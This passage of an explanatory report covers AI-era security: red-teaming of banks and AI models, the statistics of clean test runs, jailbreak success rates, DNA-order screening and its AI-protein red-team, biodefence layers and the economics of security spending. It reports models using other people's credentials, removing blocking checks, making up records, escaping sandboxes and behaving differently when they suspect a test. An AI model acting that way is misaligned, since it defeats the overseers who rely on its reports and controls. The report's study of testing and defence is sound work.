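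Simultaneous attacks are even harder to recover from, because many recovery plans depend on the same help. Utilities lend one another crews and equipment after storms, but this works only if some of them are unaffected. The joint isolation guide warns that operators in a crisis will compete for suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. For example, ten hospitals may each have a generator and a fuel contract but depend on the same few delivery trucks.

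*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, focuses on coordinating the national response. CISA is supposed to lead that response but lacks clear authority to direct other government bodies. The analysis proposes strengthening that authority and setting up a physical operations centre where agencies could work together if digital communications failed. This could help direct scarce crews and fuel to the places that need them most, but it would not increase the supply of either. The analysis barely covers segmentation or manual operation at the plants.

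The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, deals more directly with industrial operators. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for operational technology, and resilience during disruption. The coalition is an industry body whose members include companies that sell security products for industrial systems and would benefit from much of the spending it wants. But what happened in Ukraine and Romania is consistent with its central argument that keeping services running should be a main aim of AI security policy.

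Trained people are probably the hardest resource to keep in reserve. Suppose restoring a substation takes one crew an hour, including the drive. Ten crews could restore 30 substations in three hours, which is how long Kyivoblenergo took, but three crews would need ten hours. If the control system stayed down, some crews would have to remain on site to operate the equipment, leaving fewer to help elsewhere. A utility can store a spare controller for years, but its crews need regular practice to remember how to run the plant without one.

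## What does a red team's result prove?

A utility can test whether its crews can still run a plant by hand by switching off the controls for a day. Testing whether an intruder could reach those controls is harder, because a red team has to imitate the intruder convincingly without doing damage. Operators want the exercise to find weaknesses they can repair and to indicate how safe the system is. Red-teaming is good at finding weaknesses, but it gives much weaker evidence of safety, especially when the team finds nothing.

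### A red-team test at a bank

Financial regulators have set out how to red-team in unusual detail. EU law requires certain financial firms to test their systems with a realistic attack at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run such a test. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. A TIBER test covers the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, and copies the methods of attackers who might plausibly target it.

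Very few people at the bank know about the test. A small "control team" runs it, and a test manager from the supervising authority oversees it. The bank's own defenders, known as the blue team, normally learn of it only when the attack is over, so the test shows how they perform on an ordinary working day. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In the first six months, the bank lists the critical functions to test, usually no more than ten, and the computer systems behind them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a goal for the attackers such as altering data or interrupting a service. It also hires the testers and a separate firm to gather intelligence.
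2. Over four to six weeks, the intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and what an outsider can learn about it. The control team then picks at least three scenarios. Between them they must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the secrecy of information.
3. The testers spend two or three weeks writing a plan, which lists the methods they may and may not use.
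4. They attack for at least 12 weeks and report to the control team every week.
5. Within ten weeks of the end, the testers and the blue team each write a report, then go through the attack together step by step. They also discuss what the testers could have done with more time.
6. The bank writes a summary and a repair plan, which are due eight weeks after the test manager finishes assessing the two reports.

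The whole process can take more than a year. The testers attack systems that customers are using, so a mistake could crash a service or expose data. The control team can suspend the test if something goes wrong.

Twelve weeks is short compared with the time a patient attacker might take. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a connection to the internal network, and record that it did so. The testers can then examine the inner defences even when the outer ones have held.

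### Testing an AI model

Testers of an AI model also choose which kind of failure to look for. They can try to get dangerous help from the model, which tests its safeguards against misuse, or they can look for situations in which the model itself breaks the rules while doing legitimate work.

OpenAI hires outside specialists to try to get past all of its defences, as a determined and well-funded adversary would. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without severely hampering defenders.

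OpenAI increasingly uses AI agents as auditors. An auditor sets the model a task, watches what it does and changes the task to make misbehaviour more likely. According to the company's *How we measure alignment*, auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Some models made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

When an audit exposes a gap in OpenAI's standard tests, researchers confirm the finding and turn it into a fixed test that they can run on later models. This retest shows whether a repair worked and whether the fault has come back, which happens easily because developers retrain their models often.

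The rules of a test also determine what its result means. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated attack on a company network. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The test therefore measured what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* in The Straits Times.

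### Finding weaknesses and estimating safety

A team looking for weaknesses should search wherever it expects to find them, using inside information, following up lucky discoveries and dropping lines of attack that lead nowhere. To estimate how often a system fails, the team should instead use test cases that resemble real use, keep the system the same throughout, and count every attempt, including the uninteresting ones.

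If testers reach a bank's payment system after the control team gives them a login (a "leg-up"), the bank learns a good deal about what could follow a break-in but very little about how often an outsider would obtain a login.

Tests that tempt an AI model to misbehave have the same limitation. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and put Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is good evidence that the newer model behaves better under temptation, but the 3.1% rate doesn't measure how often it would break out during normal work, which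 seldom requires escaping.

Repairs make the failure rate even harder to estimate. Suppose a model fails five of 300 tests, the developer fixes those failures, and the model then passes all 300. The second run shows that the repairs worked on those five cases. It provides little evidence about the overall failure rate, because the developer changed the model to pass these tests. A fair estimate would need 300 new tests.

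The ECB's TIBER tests have no pass or fail. The certificate at the end confirms only that the bank ran the test properly, not that the bank is secure.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of uses, and that testers draw n cases at random from the same kinds of use. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

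(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the answer is very close to

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than 1%, but 300 tests cannot show that it is.

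The table shows how the bound changes with the number of tests. The last column gives the chance that the tests would miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |
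| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | almost zero |

A system that fails once in 10,000 uses will probably pass 300 tests, then fail about 100 times in its first million uses. That hardly matters if each failure is a clumsy chatbot answer, but it might if each one gives usable advice on making a weapon.

AI developers may be able to afford 30,000 tests because they can automate them, but no bank could stage that many red-team exercises. Even for a developer, the bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and someone recognises every failure. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot put a model in every possible situation, that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

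### Attackers do not choose at random

The rule of three describes accidents and ordinary use much better than it describes attacks. Suppose a filter on an AI model handles 9,999 kinds of request correctly and fails on one. If users spread their requests evenly across all 10,000 kinds, the filter fails on one request in 10,000. An attacker who finds the exception can use it every time, with a success rate of 100%.

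Adding more random tests does not solve this problem, but skilled attackers who search for the exception may. Even then, their result holds only for the kinds of attack they tried. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a layered test system stopped every standard attack on one set of dangerous questions, but failed most of the time against an attack designed for layered systems.

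### Scope, time and skill

A red team tests only what its instructions allow. Under the TIBER framework, a large bank may leave out some critical functions if it explains why. The testers might not attack all the remaining functions, depending on the scenarios and how the attack develops. The law and professional ethics also bar them from methods that a criminal or hostile state could use, such as bribing or threatening an employee.

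The control team may base one of its three scenarios on something other than a known threat, such as a method that experts expect but nobody has used yet. This slightly reduces the risk that a red team prepares a bank only for past attacks.

Time limits the testing of AI models more than the testing of banks. Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by 10 November, ten weeks later. Even the minimum attack phase of a single TIBER test is longer than that. The comparison is a bit unfair, because developers can test a model before its release and many of their tests run automatically. But an outside team that spent three months attacking one version would end up studying an old model. Commercial pressure to shorten tests makes this worse. OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not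 be enough for the next.

Results also depend on the searcher's skill, which is easy to overlook when the search finds nothing. One way to measure that skill is to count the known weaknesses the searcher finds. Help Net Security reported that when Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software flaws that others had published, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and the weaker Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. A company that relied on those other models might have thought its code was free of flaws.

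Testing on known flaws probably overstates how well the search works, because someone has already found each of them and some may have been in a model's training data. An operator can also hire two teams to work separately and apply the overlap estimate described earlier for software flaws to their findings.

### How well do safeguards on AI models hold?

The best general picture for 2025 comes from *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*. It compiles developers' figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model input designed to get round its safeguards. The success rate had been falling slightly, but skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, and one project that invited the public to attack models had recorded more than 60,000 successful attacks.

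A red team's success rate depends heavily on how many attempts it makes. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to work, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would correspond to about a 6.7% chance on a single attempt. A developer could truthfully report either number, but the lower one would make the system seem much safer.

More recent results vary widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan reports attack success rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on many of these tests, but its own model's poor result doesn't suggest favouritism. If 2.3% is the chance that a single attempt works, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is about 21%,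 and for a hundred attempts it is about 90%. Even so, an attacker who can choose among models has little reason to attack the best-defended one. The 2025 figures come from different tests, so comparing them with these doesn't show how much safeguards have improved.

Some developers now report the worst bypass anyone has found, as well as an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a particularly serious way past the model's safeguards. That is encouraging, but the strength of any negative result depends on how thorough the search was. The filters also block some harmless requests, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for an extra margin of safety. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security.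 Outsiders could judge that claim better if they knew how long skilled people had spent attacking each version.

Anthropic, however, raised its overall estimate of the risk that the model's own conduct would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. This seems a sensible way to use test results, because a failure the testers did not anticipate should reduce confidence in the other tests as well.

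### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently during a red-team exercise than in real use, whereas a bank's computers work the same way in both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of new models, several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than researchers expected. Models also increasingly suspect they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

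In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to influence something the model chose to do, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that cites these figures, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because the direction is not obvious. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

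For estimating a failure rate, this problem is worse than a small sample. The rule of three assumes that each test case is a random draw from real use. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, three million clean tests may give a precise estimate only of how it behaves in tests. OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by basing some on real conversations with identifying details removed, but a model can still detect an odd reply from a simulated tool.

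### Findings that nobody repairs

A red team's report protects people only if somebody acts on it. The ECB therefore requires the bank's repair plan to give, for each fault, the cause, the proposed remedy, an expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. Supervisors can use the plan to follow up, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025).

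Identifying the cause matters because defenders can easily block the testers' exact route without fixing the weakness that allowed it. If testers got into a bank with one employee's stolen password, the bank could change that password in a minute. The underlying fault may be that a password alone was enough to get in, and fixing that could take months.

The authority issues the certificate once it has approved the summary and the repair plan, so a bank may hold a certificate while some of its weaknesses are still open. The next full test may be three years away. A cheaper retest, in which someone repeats the attack steps that worked after each repair, would catch many incomplete fixes sooner. Banks restrict access to test reports because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many findings stay open. The slow repair of open-source software suggests that the number may not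 be small.

### Is a higher cost of attack enough?

Defenders of AI safeguards can reasonably argue that no safeguard is unbreakable, and that one that takes a skilled attacker hours to bypass is much better than one that takes minutes. The strongest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had studied more than 30 leading systems over two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its red team needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) in one generation of models, and several hours in the next. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the findings in December 2025, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But AISI still found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

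A 40-fold increase would turn ten minutes into nearly seven hours. That is probably enough to stop bored or impulsive people. Most would-be attackers are less skilled than AISI's experts, so they would need longer. Each additional attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools, which is useful because a guard should arrive before the time is up.

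So the value of those hours depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose a bypass takes seven hours to find. If the developer detects and closes it within a day, the attacker has to spend another seven hours for each further day of access. If it stays open for 90 days, the attacker has spent less than five minutes per day of access. A universal bypass is also easy to share, so thousands of others may use what one person found in seven hours.

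The price of an hour's work may also fall. AISI spent five months building and securing the network for its most difficult cyber test. Two OpenAI models completed the test, one of them in just over five hours without human help. Getting past a model's safeguards is a different task, but AI could make both cheaper. AISI's 40-fold figure describes work by its human red team, so developers should repeat the measurement with AI attackers and report the cost in money as well as in hours.

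## What can these defences do against AI-assisted biological attack?

Someone who gets past an AI model's safeguards and obtains instructions for a biological weapon still has to make it, and the weapon still has to infect or poison people. Defenders can intervene at both points, but they cannot patch the human body as they would software. The closest equivalent is a vaccine, and no vaccine for a new disease has ever been ready within days.

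Hardening, red-teaming and redundancy all apply to biological attack. For hardening, companies that make DNA to order can check what they sell and to whom, and building owners can clean the air. Researchers can red-team those sales checks, and stockpiled masks provide redundancy. The table lists the main layers in the order an attack would meet them. Only the first layer works before an attack starts, while the others mostly help society absorb it.

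| Layer | What it can stop | How quickly it acts | What defenders do not need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and customers | Someone obtaining the genetic material | Before an attack | The buyer's plan, if the sequence or the customer looks suspicious |
| Early detection | Unnoticed spread | Days to weeks after the first infections | Which pathogen to look for, if the test reads all the genetic material |
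| Protective equipment and cleaner air | Airborne infection | At once, if already in place | The pathogen's identity or genes |
| Stockpiles | Shortages in the first weeks | Days, if distribution works | Nearly everything in the case of masks, very little in the case of drugs and vaccines |
| Rapid vaccines | Severe illness and some infections | Months | Who made the pathogen, or how |

### Checking DNA orders

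Biologists can order DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint available. Almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA, and a few companies make the more complex sequences.

Jason Gammack, an executive at one such company, describes the usual checks. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this is largely an honour system, and a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

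The checks rarely catch anyone. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity there, infers that close to zero people may be attempting misuse. That is somewhat reassuring, but the count leaves out people the software missed and people who went to a less careful supplier.

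### Red-teaming the screening software

The best-known test of this software began at Microsoft in 2023. Bruce Wittmann, who designs proteins with AI, and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, wanted to know whether freely available design tools could disguise a dangerous protein. Their study appeared in *Science* as part of *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

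The team started from 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and generated about 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Each variant had a different sequence from the original but, if the design worked, a similar shape and function. The researchers then gave the corresponding DNA sequences to four screening tools.

The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants, and one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. The researchers kept the weakness secret while the toolmakers prepared repairs. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the repaired tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that scored as more likely to work on computer measures. Only people whom an independent non-profit judges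 to have a legitimate need can get the detailed data.

The team never made any of the proteins in this test, so a design that the software missed may not be a working toxin. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to check whether such designs work. It suggested that the AI tools it tested may struggle to change a protein enough to evade the repaired software without stopping the protein from working. Repeated attempts are also riskier for an attacker here than against a computer network, because every flagged order comes with a customer's name and address.

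*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by using much shorter pieces of DNA. Two of the four repaired tools performed well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The paper concludes that screening would probably flag orders even from a determined adversary using today's common design tools.

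Screening software recognises dangerous sequences by their resemblance to known ones, so it is expected to fail against proteins that do the same harm but resemble nothing in the database. Current design tools seem largely unable to make such proteins. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a sequence does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case, but nobody has a version ready for use. In September 2025, scientists published the first working virus genomes generated entirely by AI. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a detection programme, they are similar enough to natural viruses for existing screening to catch them.

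### Who has to screen?

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three government policies: voluntary screening guidance, screening conditions on public research funding, and compulsory screening. At the end of 2026, Britain has voluntary guidance, the United States attaches conditions to research funding, and the EU is considering compulsory screening.

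The American policy dates from 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in a laboratory, must run only jobs that an approved screening tool has authorised.

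The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will red-team both the software and the suppliers. This would be better than letting suppliers vouch for themselves, if NIST gets the money to do it.

The policy does not cover companies and individuals without federal funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but found some of the wording vague, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it does not address benchtop machines already in use, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The Senate version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

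Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that ministers are now considering a law, but that British rules can achieve little unless other centres of DNA production act too. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would impose screening and reporting duties, including for benchtop machines (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). In June 2026, EU ministers agreed their position on a companion directive about modified microbes and organs (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*), but the screening rules are in a separate regulation.

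These gaps matter because buyers can choose their supplier. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. It thinks partial coverage can work if would-be attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may also adopt American rules to keep access to American customers.

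### Noticing an outbreak early

If a contagious pathogen gets past these checks and begins to spread, early detection is important. If cases double every week, an outbreak detected five weeks earlier is one thirty-second of the size when it is found.

Most medical tests look for a pathogen that a doctor already suspects. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. According to King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy*, British hospitals are extending its use from a handful of National Health Service trusts towards thirty, in the hope of identifying a new disease in its first patients. AI may also help. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a pathogen and make it easier to detect.

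Hospitals can only test people who come to them, so they would be slow to detect a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill. Broad sequencing of samples from sewage or air travellers may be a better way to find such a disease, but no country has yet shown that it can catch a new pandemic at the start.

Earlier detection also saves lives only where somebody is ready to act on it. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia in late December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January, but many governments in Europe and America did not impose strong measures until March.

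### Masks and clean air

Respirators and air filters catch particles regardless of what they contain, so redesigning a virus to evade screening software or a vaccine doesn't help it get through them. An N95 respirator, the standard American type, must filter out at least 95% of test particles of about the size that is hardest to catch.

The weak point of respirators is how people use them, because a respirator protects much less if it fits badly or comes off at lunch. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (2021), Jason Abaluck and colleagues reported one of the largest trials during the pandemic, covering 600 villages in Bangladesh and more than 340,000 adults. Free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. Most people in the villages still went without a mask, and the masks were cloth or surgical, so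 the trial provides little evidence of what good respirators could do if nearly everyone wore them.

Clean air needs no such cooperation once someone has installed the equipment. Fans can bring in outdoor air, filters can remove particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate microbes. Engineers often estimate the benefit with the Wells–Riley model, which in its simplest form gives a person's chance of infection as

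P = 1 − e^(−d)

where d is the dose of airborne pathogen the person inhales, in units that allow for how infectious it is. In a room where the air mixes well, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves d. If the chance of infection was 10%, it falls to about 5%. If it was 95%, because the pathogen is very infectious or the meeting very long, it falls only to 78%, and even six times as much clean air leaves it at 39%. The model also ignores people talking face to face, whom a filter across the room hardly helps.

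The field evidence that cleaning indoor air prevents infection is weaker than the physics behind it. In the early 1940s, William Wells and colleagues fitted ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia, and measles spread much less there than in schools without them. Later trials elsewhere found smaller effects or none, perhaps because the children were also catching measles on buses and at home. During COVID-19, a study of Italian classrooms linked mechanical ventilation to a reduction of at least 74% in pupils' risk of infection, but only 316 of more than 10,000 classrooms had it, and those schools may have differed in other ways. Nobody has tested how cleaning the air across a whole city affects an epidemic.

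### Stockpiles and vaccines

Protective equipment that hasn't been delivered yet is not much use in the first weeks of an outbreak. In March 2020, American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a year of severe pandemic. Hospitals reused disposable respirators while governments bid against one another for supplies. Most countries had relied on the same few factories, so the shortage was a common-cause failure.

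Reusable rubber respirators would ease the problem, because each can replace many disposable ones and its owner can keep it for years. They would also help keep waterworks and power stations staffed. Spare controllers cannot make up for crews who are at home ill or afraid.

Stockpiled medicines protect against a narrower range of threats. The US government says it holds enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. The vaccine protects very well against smallpox and some related viruses, but it would not protect against an engineered influenza.

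Scientists cannot design a vaccine for a new pathogen until they have its genome and know which part of the pathogen the immune system should attack. Development can then be fast, as it was for COVID-19. Moderna settled on a design within days of the genome's publication, the first volunteer received a dose in March 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

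The COVID-19 vaccine took about eleven months, and people in many poor countries waited much longer. Researchers could also build on years of work on related coronaviruses. Four decades of effort have not produced a vaccine against HIV. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and vaccine funders have set a target of developing new vaccines within 100 days.

AI is supposed to help meet such targets. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing, model credits and access. Its first aims are earlier detection and faster vaccines and treatments, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. But vaccine design took only days in 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time, so the lab will make a large difference only if it can shorten those too.

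### Does biology favour the attacker?

Esvelt made the case for pessimism in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). A contagious pathogen copies itself, so one release could spread around the world, while defenders have to protect people everywhere. He expected advances in biotechnology to enable many more people to cause a pandemic, and he expected a deliberate pandemic to spread too quickly for even a very rapidly developed vaccine to stop it.

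How much AI has added to that number is uncertain. In a 2025 laboratory study, AI models frequently gave wrong advice to novices working on biological tasks, according to a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that bad advice, and not only a lack of hands-on skill, held the novices back. That is less reassuring than a lack of skill alone would be, because newer models may give better advice, whereas manual skill takes practice.

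Optimists reply that broad physical measures work against any airborne pathogen, so defenders do not have to guess what an attacker will build. Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042 is based on this idea. Esvelt accepts much of it and recommends better protective equipment and germicidal lights. He and the optimists now disagree mainly about whether enough people would have these protections in time.

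Defence does not have to be perfect everywhere. Let R₀ be the number of people whom each infected person would infect if nobody took precautions. If three measures independently cut transmission by shares a, b and c, the number falls to

R = R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

and the outbreak shrinks once R is below 1. Suppose that R₀ is 3, and that masks cut transmission by 30%, clean air by 40% and isolating the sick by 25%. Then R is about 0.95, and three mediocre layers have stopped an epidemic. If clean air reaches fewer buildings and achieves only 20%, R is 1.26 and the outbreak grows. With an R₀ of 10, which is still below most estimates for measles, even the original three measures leave R above 3.

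The percentages are invented, but they show why both sides can be right about different pathogens. The optimists are more convincing about what is physically possible, at least for moderately infectious diseases, but the pessimists describe the present more accurately, since few buildings have such equipment and few households own a good respirator. Clean air also doesn't protect people from poisoned food, and a vaccine campaign is too slow to stop a toxin that harms people within hours.

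COVID-19 tested masks, stockpiles and vaccines on a vast scale, but no attacker was adapting the virus to defeat them. DNA screening is used on orders every day but has hardly ever been tested by a real attacker. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. Reusable respirators for hospital and utility staff would be a sensible early purchase, because they could be in place long before most buildings have clean air.

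## Why do operators skip defences that work?

Most operators could order respirators, offline backups and hand-operated valves tomorrow. Whether they do depends largely on who would bear the loss from an attack. Suppose a utility faces a 5% chance of a serious breach over the life of its equipment. The breach would cost the utility $10 million and society as a whole, including the utility, $200 million. A $2 million defence would cut the chance to 2.5%.

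The utility would save 2.5% of $10 million on average, or $0.25 million, so it declines to spend $2 million. Society would have saved 2.5% of $200 million, or $5 million, for a net gain of $3 million. This can happen even when everyone at the utility is careful and well informed. Economists call the $190 million in losses that falls on other people an externality, and most explanations of neglected security start from it.

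### How much is worth spending?

The best-known answer comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published a model of security spending in 2002. Let v be the probability of a breach under current conditions and L the loss it would cause, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability to s(z, v). The net benefit is then

(v − s(z, v)) × L − z

and the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar helps less than the one before, and that no amount of money brings the probability all the way to zero. For two broad families of the function s, they proved that the best amount to spend is never more than vL/e, where e is about 2.718. That is roughly 37% of the expected loss.

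Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of losing $100 million, and spending z million dollars on security divides this chance by 1 + z. Without that spending, its expected loss is $20 million. The sum of spending and remaining expected loss, z + 20/(1 + z), is smallest when z is about 3.5, so the firm should spend about $3.5 million. The 37% ceiling on spending would be $7.4 million.

The model's spending ceiling is much higher when the externality is included. The utility's own expected loss is 5% of $10 million, or $0.5 million, which gives a ceiling of about $184,000. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review of the model, describes an extension that counts losses to everyone. Society's expected loss is $10 million, which raises the ceiling to about $3.7 million. The $2 million defence is well within that limit, although it costs more than ten times the utility's own ceiling.

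Maryland Smith (2026), the University of Maryland's business school, still presents 37% of expected loss as a practical benchmark for executives. The figure is an upper limit on spending rather than a recommended amount, and it depends on the model's assumptions. The 2016 review notes that later researchers found cases where the rule fails. A hard barrier could easily be one of them. If an $800,000 device completely removed an expected loss of $1 million, the firm should buy it, even though it costs 80% of that loss.

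### When security depends on the neighbours

Gordon and Loeb's original model covers a single firm in isolation, but most operators share networks, suppliers or software with others. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares security to a city wall. If the city's safety depends on the builders' total effort, the builder who gains most per dollar spent does all the work and the others free-ride. That builder does too little because they ignore the benefit to everyone else. If safety depends on the lowest stretch of wall, the builder who gains least per dollar spent sets the height for everyone, since nobody benefits from building higher than the lowest stretch.

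When participants' costs differ, adding more participants tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. Widely used open-source software is close to a total-effort system, while fifty towns whose networks all connect through one contractor are closer to a weakest-link system.

An operator's precautions can also be worth less when others neglect theirs. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows this with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening catches bombs in an airline's own bags but not in bags transferred from the other airline, which is how a bomb reached Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. In the paper's example, an airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb itself. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20% chance that a bomb arrives from there. An explosion costs 1,000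 and screening costs 95. If the other airline screens, screening reduces the expected loss by 100, which is more than it costs. If the other airline does not, the reduction is only 80, because a transferred bomb could explode anyway.

If the other airline screens, an airline that screens its own bags saves 10% of 1,000, or 100, which is more than the 95 that screening costs. If the other airline does not screen, screening saves only 80, because there is a one-in-five chance that a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to. When neither screens, each has an expected loss of 280, although both could have been safe at a cost of 95 each.

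Computer networks are worse, because one infected machine can infect all the others. With n members, of whom none of the others is protected, protecting oneself is worth

p × L × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

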